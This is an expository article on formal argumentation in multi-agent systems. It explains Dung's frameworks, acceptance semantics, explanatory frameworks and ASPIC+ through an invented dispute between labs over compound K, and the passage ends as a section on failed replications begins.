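# Argumentation in multi-agent systems: how agents support and challenge shared scientific claims

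## Claims, evidence and disagreement as a graph

Formal argumentation is a field of logic and artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a graph. The nodes are arguments, an arrow from one argument to another means that the first counts against the second, and a fixed rule determines from the arrows which arguments to accept. Researchers have applied such graphs to legal cases, medical decisions, negotiations and scientific controversies. The arguments usually come from several *agents*, which can be people, laboratories, simulated scientists or AI systems. The *claim* is the statement they are disputing.

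An invented example illustrates the parts of the graph. Lab A gives compound K to mice with tumours, finds that the tumours grow more slowly than those in untreated mice, and reports that K slows tumour growth in mice. Lab B repeats the experiment, finds no difference between treated and untreated mice, and concludes that K has no effect. Lab C then analyses Lab B's stock of K and shows that it had degraded.

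### Measurement, claim and argument

Lab A's report contains a set of tumour measurements, a claim about K, and the reasoning that leads from the measurements to the claim. People ordinarily call all of this a "finding". *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which describes Lara, a language for AI agents that do research, separates the three. To show why this is useful, it gives the example of a reviewer who objects that two methods ran under different conditions, so their scores do not establish a claimed improvement, even though the scores may be accurate.

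The measurements are *evidence*. The premises of an *argument* are evidence and, usually, some background assumptions, and one or more steps of inference connect them to a conclusion. In Lab A's argument, the conclusion is the claim, and the premises are that one group of mice received K, that another did not, that the groups were otherwise alike, and that tumours grew more slowly in the first group.

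Separating the claims from the evidence makes it easier to see where Labs A and B disagree. They drew conflicting conclusions, but their measurements do not conflict. Lab A's mice responded differently from Lab B's, and both sets of numbers may be right. Lab C did not measure tumours and has made no claim about whether K works.

The unit here is the argument, and a published paper may contain several arguments or long passages without any. *Micropublications* (2013), a model for describing biomedical papers in machine-readable form, treats a publication as an argument made up of experiments, data and a reasoned interpretation of them. The simplest claim in that model is a statement with an attribution, which tells the reader which agent asserts it. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) notes that a map of the evidence on a question can leave out an article's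 review of past work or its case for why the question matters, since these parts may contribute nothing to the evidence.

### Why new results can overturn a finding but not a proof

Lab A's argument could be good and still fail. Philosophers call such an inference *defeasible*, meaning that it gives a reason for its conclusion, but new information can take that reason away. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses swans to contrast this with deduction. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a reason to think that all swans are white. Discovering a black swan in Australia forces them to give up that conclusion, though their earlier observations remain correct. Anyone who gives up the conclusion of a deductive argument must also give up at least one of its premises.

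Mathematical proofs are deductive, and Prakken (2018) notes in *Argument* that mathematics admits no other kind of argument, while law and medicine rely on defeasible ones. If a referee finds a mistake in a supposed proof, it was never a proof. No later experiment can overturn a correct proof, because adding premises to a valid deduction leaves its conclusion in place, a property logicians call monotonicity. Van Eemeren and Verheij (2017) give an example in *Argumentation Theory in Formal and Computational Perspective*. If Edith goes to Vienna or Rome, and she does not go to Rome, then she goes to Vienna, whatever else we learn about her. A logic for defeasible reasoning cannot be monotonic.

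Pollock lists several kinds of defeasible inference that people rely on daily, and Lab B's argument uses at least three of them. Its staff trusted their instrument readings (perception). They generalized from the mice in their cages to mice in general (induction). They also presumed that something true a while ago is still true now, which Pollock calls temporal projection. In his example, a person looks at a clock tower on one side of a courtyard, then turns to one on the other side, and reports that the clocks agree because both read 2:45. The person has assumed that the first clock did not jump in the meantime. Lab B likewise assumed that a bottle that contained K on delivery still contained K on the day of dosing, and Lab C's analysis is a reason to think that it did not.

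One could turn Lab B's reasoning into a deduction by adding everything it took for granted as premises, such as that the stock was intact, that the groups were comparable and that the experiment was large enough to detect an effect, though the list has no obvious end. All the doubt would then fall on the premises and none on the inference. Some formal systems work this way. Prakken grants that they have merits but doubts that they can cover all argument. His example is the generalisation that men usually have no beard. A reasoner who treats this as a strict but uncertain rule can reverse it and conclude that people with beards are usually not men, because logic allows strict rules to be reversed in this way. A defeasible rule does not allow the reversal. This seems a good reason to let agents challenge inferences as well as premises.

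### The dispute over compound K as a graph

An *attack* is a relation in which one argument, if accepted, gives a reason to reject another. It may target the other argument's conclusion, a premise, or the step between them. The dispute over K has three arguments and three attacks. The letter d stands for "degraded".

| Argument | Agent | Evidence | Conclusion | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
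| a | Lab A | Tumours grew more slowly in treated mice | K slows tumour growth in mice | b |
| b | Lab B | No difference between treated and untreated mice | K has no effect | a |
| d | Lab C | Analysis of Lab B's stock | Lab B's stock of K had degraded | b |

Arguments a and b attack each other because their conclusions cannot both be true. Argument d attacks b, but b does not attack d, because Lab B's tumour measurements provide no evidence about the chemistry of its stock.

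Most current work of this kind descends from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which defines an *argumentation framework* as a pair consisting of a set of arguments and a relation containing the attacks between them. For compound K, the set is {a, b, d} and the relation is {(a, b), (b, a), (d, b)}. The definition does not include what the arguments say or who made them.

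Dung's opening example has the same structure. Two people whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with a government that does not recognise it. The second answers that the first man's government also refuses to recognise his. Neither has won yet. The first then calls the second man's government a terrorist government, which, if true, would justify his own side's refusal to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first man has had the last word. Lab A is in his position, except that a third party made the final argument in its favour.

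*Support* is the counterpart of attack. One argument supports another argument or a claim if accepting the first gives a reason to accept the second. Argument a supports the claim that K slows tumour growth. Lab A may welcome argument d, but d doesn't support the claim, because an analysis of spoiled stock doesn't show what fresh K would do. Dung's framework contains only attacks. Other researchers added support later, as described in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*, a retrospective on his paper.

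A reader could find the same facts in the three papers, but would have to work out again which result bears on which. Counting the results for and against K is worse, because it gives one on each side and leaves out Lab C, which treated no mice. If three more laboratories bought K from the spoiled batch and also found no effect, the count would become four against and one for. In a graph, the three new arguments would also attack a, but Lab C's analysis would give a reason to reject them along with b, provided someone checked that the batch was the same.

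The arrows also let anyone recompute the verdict when something changes, without rereading Lab A's paper. While a is the only argument, it is accepted. When b is added, a cautious rule leaves both undecided. When d is added, b is rejected and a is accepted again, because nothing attacks d. Suppose Lab B then finds a sealed sample from the week of the experiment, showing that the stock was intact when the mice received it and spoiled only afterwards. This is a new argument against d. If it holds, a and b are both undecided again.

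Real disputes seldom contain an argument as secure as d was before the sealed sample was found. The *25 years later* retrospective describes a medical debate in which guidelines favour one drug and a recent clinical trial favours another. Some experts say that the trial rests on too little evidence, and others say that it has enough. The two drug arguments attack each other, as do the two expert arguments, and the objection to the trial also attacks the drug argument that relies on the trial. Every argument has at least one attacker, so the cautious rule accepts none of them. The graph still shows that settling whether the trial was large enough would help more than further debate about the guidelines.

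Someone has to draw the arrows, and *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* warns that different analysts may see different structure in the same text. In the K graph, an analyst who takes Lab B to have said only "K as supplied to us did nothing" will draw no conflict between a and b. Another might split Lab B's paper into two arguments, one that the experiment showed no difference and another that K therefore has no effect, and aim Lab C's attack only at the second. The graph is therefore open to dispute, though a written arrow is easier to dispute than an impression left by reading.

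### Acceptance and truth

Accepting argument a means that it survives the arguments put against it so far, not that K slows tumour growth. Lab A might have put its healthier mice in the treated group, and nobody has checked. Prakken therefore ties confidence in an argument to the search for counterarguments, because finding none means more after a thorough search. In a little-studied area of science, an argument may be unattacked only because few people have looked for objections.

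Rejected arguments can have true conclusions too. In another of Pollock's examples, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark removes the listener's reason for believing Herbert, but Herbert may be right by accident. Lab B may likewise be right about K, even though its stock was spoiled.

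Accepting is also different from believing. The retrospective points out that a person may accept a supreme court's decision without believing it is correct. Similarly, a laboratory might accept that *a* stands, given the arguments on record, while expecting the next experiment to overturn it.

### Where the idea came from

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out the parts of an argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their introduction to a volume on his model, describe an argument as the defence of a claim against a questioner. Lab A first states its *claim*. When the questioner asks what the claim is based on, the lab presents its *data*. When the questioner asks how the data support the claim, the lab gives a *warrant*, such as the principle that a difference between otherwise similar groups justifies crediting the treatment. The warrant rests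 on its *backing*, which here is long experience with controlled experiments. A *qualifier* such as "presumably" marks how strongly the conclusion holds, and a *rebuttal* names the circumstances in which the warrant would not apply. Philosophers were hostile to the model at first, but specialists in law and psychology adopted it, and computer scientists followed much later.

The word "defeasible" came from law. H. L. A. Hart introduced it into legal philosophy in 1948, and by Pollock's account Roderick Chisholm first brought it into the theory of knowledge in 1957. Pollock worked from 1967 onwards on what makes a reason fail. Around 1980, AI researchers who didn't know this literature arrived at the same idea and called it "nonmonotonic logic". Pollock pointed out in a 1987 article that the two were the same, and *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence* (van Eemeren and colleagues, 2014)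 treats that article as a turning point. Pollock still thought much of the AI work was mathematically sophisticated but naive about knowledge.

Nicholas Rescher comes closest among these philosophers to the subject of shared scientific claims. In *A Controversy-Oriented Approach to the Theory of Knowledge* (1977), he objected to a tradition of asking how a lone thinker can become certain, and started instead from how people convince one another. The book's last chapter presents a "disputational model of scientific inquiry".

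In 1995, Dung set aside the inner structure of arguments and studied only the attacks between them. He showed that several existing systems, including Pollock's, were special cases of the resulting theory. By the time of the retrospective, his paper had more than 4,000 citations.

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many autonomous programs interact, could use these ideas because their programs needed a way to give each other reasons. The *First International Workshop on Argumentation in Multi-Agent Systems* (ArgMAS) met at Columbia University in New York in July 2004. In the invited talk, the philosopher Jonathan Adler proposed treating argument as a way to correct one's own beliefs, since another agent, whose judgement one does not control, can expose weaknesses that one is badly placed to see. The organisers listed scientific inquiry among the applications, along with team formation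 and deliberative democracy, but none of the thirteen full papers on the preliminary programme had science in its title. Negotiation and persuasion took up much more of the programme. By ArgMAS's own figures, the workshops had between 20 and 33 participants a year up to 2009. The eleventh workshop met in Paris in 2014.

Šešelja and Straßer (2013), in *Abstract Argumentation and Explanation Applied to Scientific Debates*, extended Dung's frameworks so that a graph could also show what each rival view explains. They and two co-authors surveyed computer simulations of arguing agents in a 2025 issue of the *Journal of Applied Logics*.

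## Deciding which arguments survive attack

Dung's framework represents arguments and the attacks between them. A separate rule, called a *semantics*, determines which arguments to accept. Dung defined four in 1995, and Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin review seven later ones in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*. The rules differ mostly in how they treat disputes that neither side has won, which are common in science.

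### Sets of arguments that an agent can hold together

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. In the dispute over compound K, {a, b} is not conflict-free because Lab A's and Lab B's arguments attack each other. The set {a, d}, which contains Lab A's argument and Lab C's analysis of the spoiled stock, is conflict-free.

A set *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. The set {d} defends a, because only b attacks a, and d attacks b. Argument a also defends itself, because it attacks b. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*. Dung's idea was that a rational agent accepts an argument only if they can answer every attack on it using arguments they already accept.

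With a, b and d on record, the admissible sets are {a}, {d}, {a, d} and the empty set, since an agent who accepts nothing has nothing to defend. Dung's four semantics select from the admissible sets as follows:

- A *complete* set is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. The set {a} is not complete here, because nothing attacks d, so any set defends it.
- The *grounded* set is the smallest complete set. Every graph has exactly one.
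- A *preferred* set is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Every graph has at least one and may have several.
- A *stable* set is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some graphs have none.

Every stable set is preferred, and every preferred set is complete. Dung describes complete sets as suiting a confident agent, who believes everything they can defend. Many scientists are less confident. A referee may have no answer to a paper's argument and still not accept it. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) proposes rules that let such agents leave out arguments they could defend. These rules are stricter than admissibility and looser than completeness.

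### Computing the grounded set

Anyone can find the grounded set of a small graph by hand:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument once you have rejected all its attackers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave the remaining arguments undecided.

Dung's own definition of the grounded set is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. In a finite graph, we can find this set by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set ∅. Adding arguments to a set never reduces what it defends, so each round keeps every argument that earlier rounds accepted. Because the number of arguments is finite, some round must eventually add nothing new, and the set reached at that point is the grounded set.

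With only a and b, F(∅) = ∅, so the grounded set is empty. There are two preferred sets, {a} and {b}, because each argument defends itself against the other. With d added, F(∅) = {d}, and then F({d}) = {d, a}, because d attacks b, the only attacker of a. Applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded set is {d, a}.

Lab B now argues from its sealed sample that the stock was sound on the day of dosing. This argument, e, attacks Lab C's argument d, which infers the stock's state on that day from its later state. F(∅) is now {e}, and a second round adds nothing, because e attacks only d and leaves a and b attacking each other.

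| Arguments on record | Grounded set | Preferred sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | {a} | {a} |
| a, b | empty | {a} and {b} |
| a, b, d | {d, a} | {d, a} |
| a, b, d, e | {e} | {e, a} and {e, b} |

### Reinstatement

When d defeated b, a became accepted again, which is called *reinstatement*. An argument is reinstated only if all its attackers are defeated, so e helps Lab B less than d helped Lab A. Argument e removes one attacker of b, but a still attacks b, so b moves only from rejected to undecided. If the attack had run only from b to a, e would have fully reinstated b, and a would have been rejected.

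Dung's rules give a reinstated argument the same status it had before anyone attacked it. People do not seem to reason this way. Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, discuss experiments that Iyad Rahwan and colleagues published in 2010. Participants read, for instance, that Alex's car battery was not working, so the car would halt. They then read an objection, that someone had changed the battery that day, and a reply, that the garage had been closed, so nobody could have changed it. Their average confidence that the car would halt fell after the objection and rose after the reply, but not to its original level.

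Prakken and de Winter do not think this shows that reinstated arguments deserve less credence. Hearing one objection may have reminded participants of others, such as an old or dirty battery. They add that if people are testing a hypothesis by searching for counterarguments, an argument that has survived one attempted refutation is arguably better justified than one that nobody has tested. Lab A cannot claim this benefit, because argument d shows only that Lab B had not tested working K, not that Lab A's finding passed Lab B's test. Returning a to its earlier status, and no higher, seems right here.

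### Cautious and permissive policies for a research community

When a graph has several preferred sets, agents still need a rule for deciding which arguments to accept. *Credulous* acceptance requires an argument to be in at least one of the sets, while *sceptical* acceptance requires it to be in all of them. A research community could be cautious and accept only the arguments in the grounded set, or be permissive and accept any argument in at least one preferred set.

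In the even dispute between a and b, the cautious policy accepts neither argument. The permissive policy accepts either one, but not both together, so Lab A can go on working as if K slows tumours and Lab B as if it does nothing. Ten more laboratories on Lab A's side would change neither result, because neither policy depends on the number of arguments on each side.

The permissive policy would be a poor way to compile a shared list of established findings, because the list would then contain a contradiction. It is better suited to deciding what research to continue. Šešelja, in *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*, uses the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it. She argues that even the best theories may fail, so a science needs alternatives that people have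 already developed. A community could therefore use a cautious policy when writing treatment guidelines and the permissive one when awarding grants.

Sceptical acceptance over preferred sets is a compromise, and it sometimes accepts more than the grounded rule. Suppose the only objection to a climate reconstruction is a temperature record, and two critics attack that record. One argues that the sensor read too high and the other that it read too low, so they also attack each other. Every preferred set contains one critic's argument and therefore defends the reconstruction. Under the grounded rule, neither critic's argument is accepted, so the record and the reconstruction remain undecided too. Here the compromise seems to give the better answer, since the record is wrong whichever critic is right. A more suspicious reader might take the critics' disagreement as a sign that neither understands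 the sensor.

When three arguments attack each other in a cycle, the permissive policy accepts nothing, just as the cautious one does. Suppose Lab P's calibration shows that Lab Q's instrument is faulty, Lab Q's shows the same of Lab R's, and Lab R's shows the same of Lab P's. An agent who accepts P's argument has to defend it against R's. Only Q's argument attacks R's, and the agent can't accept Q's as well because P's attacks it. The same reasoning applies to Q's and R's arguments, so the only admissible set is the empty one. With a fourth laboratory in the ring, the arguments of alternate laboratories could defend each other, and there would be two preferred sets. It is hard to see why the state of the evidence should depend on whether the number of laboratories is odd or even.

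One of the later rules, called CF2, removes this difference. As defined in Dvořák and Dunne's *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, CF2 accepts each of the largest conflict-free sets in an isolated cycle of attacks. For the three laboratories, these sets are P's argument alone, Q's alone and R's alone. An agent who picks one of them cannot answer the attack on the argument it contains.

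The stable rule performs worst, because one cycle of three arguments can leave the whole graph without a stable set. Dung shows this with five people who want to marry. Two of them love each other, and each of the other three prefers the next in a circle. The only preferred set contains the couple's marriage, which nobody threatens, but there is no stable set. Dung used the example to dispute a common opinion that a knowledge base without a stable set must contain an error, since the situation it describes may have no stable solution. In a large scientific record, however, a single cycle of this kind would prevent the stable rule from settling any other dispute. Dvořák and Dunne point out that, on the usual definition, every argument then counts as sceptically accepted, because no stable set omits it.

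None of these choices matters in a finite graph without cycles. Dung proved that such a graph has exactly one complete set, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. But two arguments with contradictory conclusions form a cycle if each attacks the other, so a community that records conflicting results will often have to make these choices.

### How much computation the rules need

The grounded algorithm is fast. Each round before the last accepts at least one new argument, so a graph of n arguments needs at most n + 1 rounds, and each round only has to look through the attacks. The permissive policy can take far longer to compute. A graph of 100 arguments has about 10³⁰ subsets, and no known method always avoids searching an enormous number of them.

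Computer scientists sort such problems into classes. A problem in P has a method whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For a problem in NP, a "yes" answer has a proof that one can check this quickly, though finding the proof may take very long. For a problem in coNP, the same holds of a "no" answer. The class Π₂ᴾ lies one level higher and involves a search within a search. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in it. Dvořák and Dunne give these results for the main questions:

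| Question | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this argument in at least one such set? | P-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this argument in every such set? | P-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this a set of that kind? | P-complete | coNP-complete | easy (logarithmic memory) |

An argument is in some preferred set if at least one admissible set contains it, and checking that a given set is admissible is quick. Showing that an argument is in every preferred set requires ruling out any preferred set without it. This is harder because recognising a preferred set requires excluding every larger admissible set.

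These are worst cases. Some kinds of graph are much easier than others, and programmers often translate the question into a formula of propositional logic and give it to an existing solver. Still, a community that wants to update its verdicts on many thousands of arguments after every new paper has a practical reason to prefer the grounded rule.

### What attacks leave out of a scientific debate

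Scientists also judge theories by what they explain, which Dung's graphs do not represent. Šešelja and Straßer found three problems with using attacks alone. Two theories may withstand attack equally well while one explains more. Scientists often continue with a theory that faces an unanswered objection, although no admissible set could contain it. Rival explanations of the same fact are incompatible without being objections to each other.

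The third problem is how to represent rival explanations. Geologists in the 1920s could explain mountains by continental drift or by the contraction of the Earth, and proposing one explanation did not refute the other. If the graph has no arrow between the two theories, one conflict-free set can wrongly contain both. If each attacks the other, drift can wrongly defend an argument against an attack from contraction just because it is an alternative.

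An *explanatory argumentation framework* adds three things to the arguments and attacks. The first is a set of phenomena that need explaining, which all sides take as given. The second is an explanation relation, in which an argument can explain a phenomenon or, to deepen an explanation, another argument. The third is a symmetric incompatibility relation, and a conflict-free set cannot contain incompatible arguments. Incompatibility is not an attack, so an argument cannot defend another merely by being incompatible with its attacker.

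Šešelja and Straßer analyzed the geologists' debate. The phenomena to be explained were similar fossils on different continents, the existence of mountains, and traces of ancient glaciers on the southern continents.

| Theory | Argument | What it explains | Objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contraction | Land bridges once joined the continents | Fossils | How did the bridges disappear? |
| Contraction | A shrinking Earth lifts some rocks and sinks others | Mountains | What would make the Earth shrink? |
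| Contraction | The Earth shrinks because it cools | The shrinking | Radioactive rock produces too much heat |
| Drift | The continents were once joined and moved apart | Fossils, mountains and glaciers | How could continents plough through dense seafloor? |

The table combines four drift arguments, one for each of the three phenomena and one for how continents can float and move. The only objection in the first version of the graph is about the missing land bridges, and contractionists can answer that a shrinking Earth would have sunk the bridges. Each theory's arguments then form a preferred set. Dung's rules give no basis for choosing between the two sets, although drift explains all three phenomena and contraction explains only two.

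The full version includes the other three objections. Nothing attacks the objections about radioactivity and the seafloor, so the grounded algorithm accepts them and rejects cooling and drift. Cooling was the contractionists' answer to the question of why the Earth would shrink, so the algorithm also accepts that objection and rejects contraction. Contraction was their answer to the objection about the land bridges, so it accepts that objection and rejects the land bridges too. The accepted set consists of the four objections and explains nothing. It is also the only preferred set, so the permissive policy gives the same result.

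Šešelja and Straßer's alternative starts with all the conflict-free sets and keeps those that explain the most. Of these, it keeps the sets with the fewest unanswered attackers, and then the largest of those. The result contains the four drift arguments and the three objections to contraction. Replacing the last step with a preference for deeper explanations, and then for smaller sets, leaves only the four drift arguments.

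They also give a numerical version. Each theory has one unanswered attacker among the graph's 11 arguments, so each scores 10/11 for defence. For explanation, drift scores 3/3 and contraction 2/3. With equal weights, the totals are about 1.91 for drift and 1.58 for contraction. If a community considers a lead of one phenomenon too small to matter, both theories survive. This fits a description of geology at that time as having several rival paradigms.

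A stricter test for acceptance puts full defence before explanation, and no theory in this graph passes it. The combined verdict is that geologists should have accepted neither theory but kept working on drift. This is sensible, given that drift later led to plate tectonics, but it comes from one simplified case whose outcome was known.

The counts also depend on how an analyst divides the evidence. Listing the glacial traces on each southern continent separately would widen drift's lead without any new evidence. Attacks count equally whatever their severity, so the absence of any plausible way to move a continent counts no more than a minor complaint. Šešelja and Straßer call their measure of defence rough and suggest weighting attacks by severity. They also mention that geologists disagreed about what needed explaining. Some of Wegener's critics denied that the fit between coastlines was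 significant.

### Can the graph show that its attacks are warranted?

All these methods take the arrows as given. Prakken and de Winter object that when people draw a graph directly from a conversation, without analysing what the arguments contain, both the arrows and the verdict on which arguments survive are ad hoc. Their main example is an exchange about a hike, which other researchers had used to argue that Dung's graphs need a support relation.

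Tom proposes a hike. Ben replies that they should cancel because it is cloudy and clouds are a sign of rain. Tom answers that the clouds are only early mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says that the clouds are not mist but will not grow, so it will stay dry and the hike can go ahead. If the graph shows only a chain in which each remark attacks the previous one, Dan's remark is accepted, Tom's answer is rejected and Ben's reply is reinstated. The hike is therefore cancelled, even though Dan was in favour of it. The paper that introduced the example adds arrows for support and an attack from Dan's remark on Ben's, and in that graph the hike is accepted.

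Prakken and de Winter instead wrote out the premises and inference steps of each remark and derived the attacks from those. This produced a third graph with several preferred sets, some for the hike and some against it. They consider this the best of the three answers because nobody has settled whether the day will be rainy, sunny, or cloudy and dry. A reader could not tell which graph was right from the letters and arrows alone.

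The K dispute is open to the same objection. Suppose an analyst decides that Lab C's analysis also casts doubt on Lab B's sealed sample, and adds an attack from d to e. The grounded set is then empty, and there are three preferred sets instead of two: {a, d}, {a, e} and {b, e}. Whether the extra attack belongs in the graph depends on what the two assays measured. Amgoud (2019), in *A Replication Study of Semantics in Argumentation*, says that an argument's strength depends on the plausibility of its premises, the link from premises to claim, and how acceptable the claim already was. A plain Dung graph contains none of these.

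Prakken and de Winter still think such graphs can be very useful when people combine them with an account of what the arguments are and how they attack one another. In real applications the original arguments are available anyway, so an analyst who ignores them does so by choice. Šešelja and Straßer defend leaving out the arguments' contents. They argue that this makes a debate easier to survey and allows a graph to include arguments that rest on invalid inferences, which opponents may then attack. These are good reasons to use graphs, but they do not show that a particular arrow is correct.

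Other researchers have tried to add some of the missing information to the graph. Dauphin and Cramer, in *Extended Explanatory Argumentation Frameworks*, build on Šešelja and Straßer's framework and study graphs in which an attack can itself be attacked. In such a graph, Lab B could dispute the arrow from d to e directly. Liao (2026), in *Abstract Argumentation with Subargument Relations*, adds a relation that marks one argument as part of another, because neither attack nor ordinary support captures this dependence. For example, Lab B's argument that K has no effect includes its report that treated and untreated mice did not differ, so an error in the tumour measurements would weaken both.

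## What another lab's evidence attacks, and what a failed replication shows

Prakken and de Winter found the attacks in the hiking dispute by writing out each speaker's premises and inference steps. ASPIC+ is a general framework for doing this. It came out of a 2004–2007 European research project, and *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) is a tutorial on it. Users choose a language, a set of premises and a set of inference rules. These choices determine which arguments anyone can build and which of them attack each other, which gives a graph of arguments and attacks like Dung's.

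### Lab A's argument as a tree

Premises in ASPIC+ are either *ordinary*, which means that others may attack them, or *axioms*, which nobody may attack. Inference rules are either *strict*, meaning deductive and written →, or defeasible, written ⇒. The simplest argument is a single premise, and applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments makes a larger one. Lab A's argument *a* has five parts:

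- A1: One group of mice received K and another did not (premise).
- A2: The groups were otherwise alike (premise).
- A3: Tumours grew more slowly in the treated group (premise).
- A4: A1, A2, A3 ⇒ K slowed tumour growth in these mice.
- A5: A4 ⇒ K slows tumour growth in mice.

This is a tree with three premises as its leaves and the general claim at its root. Each part is itself an argument, and an attack on one part is also an attack on everything built on it. A mistake in the tumour measurements (A3) therefore threatens A4 and A5, while an objection to A5 alone does not affect A4. Liao had to add a relation to the abstract graph to represent this dependence, but in ASPIC+ the tree already represents it.

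### Undermining, rebutting and undercutting

To *undermine* an argument is to attack one of its ordinary premises. If Lab A's cage records show that the healthier mice went into the treated group, an argument based on those records undermines A2.

To *rebut* an argument is to attack the conclusion of one of its defeasible steps. The conclusion of Lab B's argument b, that K has no effect in mice, contradicts A5. It also implies that K had no effect in Lab A's mice, which contradicts A4. Lab A's argument contradicts Lab B's conclusion, so the two arguments rebut each other.

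An argument *undercuts* another by attacking one of its defeasible inference steps. Lab B reasoned that K has no effect because mice injected from a bottle labelled K did no better than untreated mice. Lab C's argument d is that an experiment with spoiled stock is a poor guide to what K does. It does not dispute the injections or the measurements. In ASPIC+ a defeasible rule can have a name, such as r, and an undercutter is an argument with the conclusion ¬r, meaning that r does not apply here. Nothing in Lab B's argument b contradicts that conclusion, so the arrow runs only from d to b.

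Nobody can attack a strict step or its conclusion directly, only something that came before it.

The plain graph left open whether d attacks e, Lab B's argument from its sealed sample. Writing out the arguments also helps answer this. Both arguments use defeasible inferences, and their conclusions about the stock on the day of dosing contradict each other, so each rebuts the other. An analyst who draws only the arrow from e to d has already decided that the sealed sample is better evidence.

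### Preferences between arguments

ASPIC+ makes such decisions explicit. Its users supply an ordering of the arguments, and a rebutting or undermining attack fails if the attacker ranks strictly below the part it attacks. Dung's rules then apply only to the attacks that succeed. If chemists trust a sample from the week of the experiment more than an inference from the later stock, d's attack on e fails and e stands. If they trust both equally, the cautious rule leaves d and e undecided.

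Undercutting attacks succeed whatever the ordering. This makes sense when the exception is real, because a large experiment with spoiled K is no more informative about K than a small one. But an anonymous remark about a broken freezer would also defeat Lab B's argument unless somebody attacked the remark. A community that uses ASPIC+ therefore needs to be careful about which premises it accepts.

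Modgil and Prakken describe two ways to rank arguments. The *last-link* principle compares only their final defeasible steps, and the *weakest-link* principle compares their weakest premises and steps. In one example, a person was born in Scotland and loves fitness. Someone born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, Scots presumably like whisky, and fitness lovers presumably do not. Suppose the generalisation about Scots is the most reliable of the three and the one about birthplace is the least reliable. Suppose also that the person's birthplace is less certain than their love of fitness. The last-link principle then favours the conclusion that the person likes whisky, and the weakest-link principle favours the opposite.

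They suggest that the weakest-link principle suits empirical questions, since doubt about an early step should carry through to the conclusion, and that the last-link principle may suit legal rules. The weakest-link principle seems right for compound K, because an excellent statistical analysis should not make up for a faulty measuring instrument.

Preferences can also lead a community to accept a contradiction if its rules are incomplete. A program needs a rule to recognise that "K slows tumour growth" and "K has no effect" conflict. Suppose its only such rule is the strict one that if K slows growth, it is false that K has no effect. Lab A can use this rule to rebut Lab B, but Lab B has no rule for rebutting Lab A. If the community ranks Lab B's argument higher, Lab A's attack fails, nothing defeats either argument, and the grounded set contains both.

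The remedy is to add the rule's *transposition*, which runs backwards: if K has no effect, it is false that K slows growth. Lab B can now attack, and its attack succeeds. Modgil and Prakken proved that the accepted conclusions are always consistent if the axioms are consistent, every strict rule comes with its transpositions, and the ordering meets certain conditions. Their *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation* uses a corrected version of these conditions, because Sjur Dyrkolbotn found a counterexample to the original.

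### A scheme for controlled experiments

ASPIC+ has no defeasible rules of its own. One source of them is the study of *argument schemes*, common patterns of non-deductive reasoning, each with a list of *critical questions* for testing its uses. The philosopher Douglas Walton described 26 schemes in 1996, and his later compendium with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno has 96.

One of Walton's schemes is to conclude that a statement is true because someone in a position to know has asserted it. Its critical questions are whether the person is in a position to know, whether they asserted the statement, and whether they are honest. Modgil and Prakken treat the scheme as a defeasible rule and the questions as pointers to possible attacks. A "no" to either of the first two questions would undermine a premise, while evidence of dishonesty would undercut the inference.

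Science has its own argument schemes. *Modeling the invention of a new inference rule* treats the randomized clinical trial as a scheme for medicine, and assumes that people invent, refine and abandon such schemes over time. A simple scheme for a controlled experiment would use A1 to A3 as premises, replace K and tumour growth with any treatment and outcome, and conclude that the treatment caused the difference. Lab A also generalised from its own mice, so the last two questions below concern A5.

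| Critical question | Effect of a "no" on Lab A's argument |
| --- | --- |
| Did the treated group receive the treatment as described? | Undermines A1 |
| Did the experimenters assign subjects at random? | Undermines A2 |
| Were the people measuring the outcome unaware of who had received the treatment? | Undercuts the step to A4 |
| Is the difference larger than chance would often produce? | Undercuts the step to A4 |
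| Were the subjects typical of the population in the claim? | Undercuts the step to A5 |
| Do other experiments agree? | Rebuts A5 |

In ASPIC+, merely asking such a question does not weaken an argument, because a question adds no arrow until someone backs it with an argument. So *a* stands even though nobody has checked how Lab A assigned its mice. This fits a standard account described by Godden and Walton (2007), in which successfully using a scheme creates a presumption and shifts the burden of proof to the objector. A drug regulator would probably want the burden on Lab A instead. It could require a record of random assignment as an extra premise, so that Lab A would have no argument to submit without one, and software can enforce this requirement.

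Passing every question on the list does not guarantee a good argument either. Godden and Walton hold that an argument needs a satisfactory answer to each question to succeed, but that these answers together are not sufficient. Lumer (2016) goes further in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, arguing that many of the schemes are fallacious as ways of gaining knowledge. Inference from a controlled experiment is better supported than most schemes, because statisticians can explain why random assignment makes it reliable. Still, fitting a recognised scheme is weak evidence that an argument is sound.

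### Four ways to record a failed replication

A *replication*, such as Lab B's experiment, is a new study that tests an earlier finding. Suppose only Labs A and B have reported. Saying that Lab A's finding "failed to replicate" doesn't specify which part of Lab A's argument the failure attacks.

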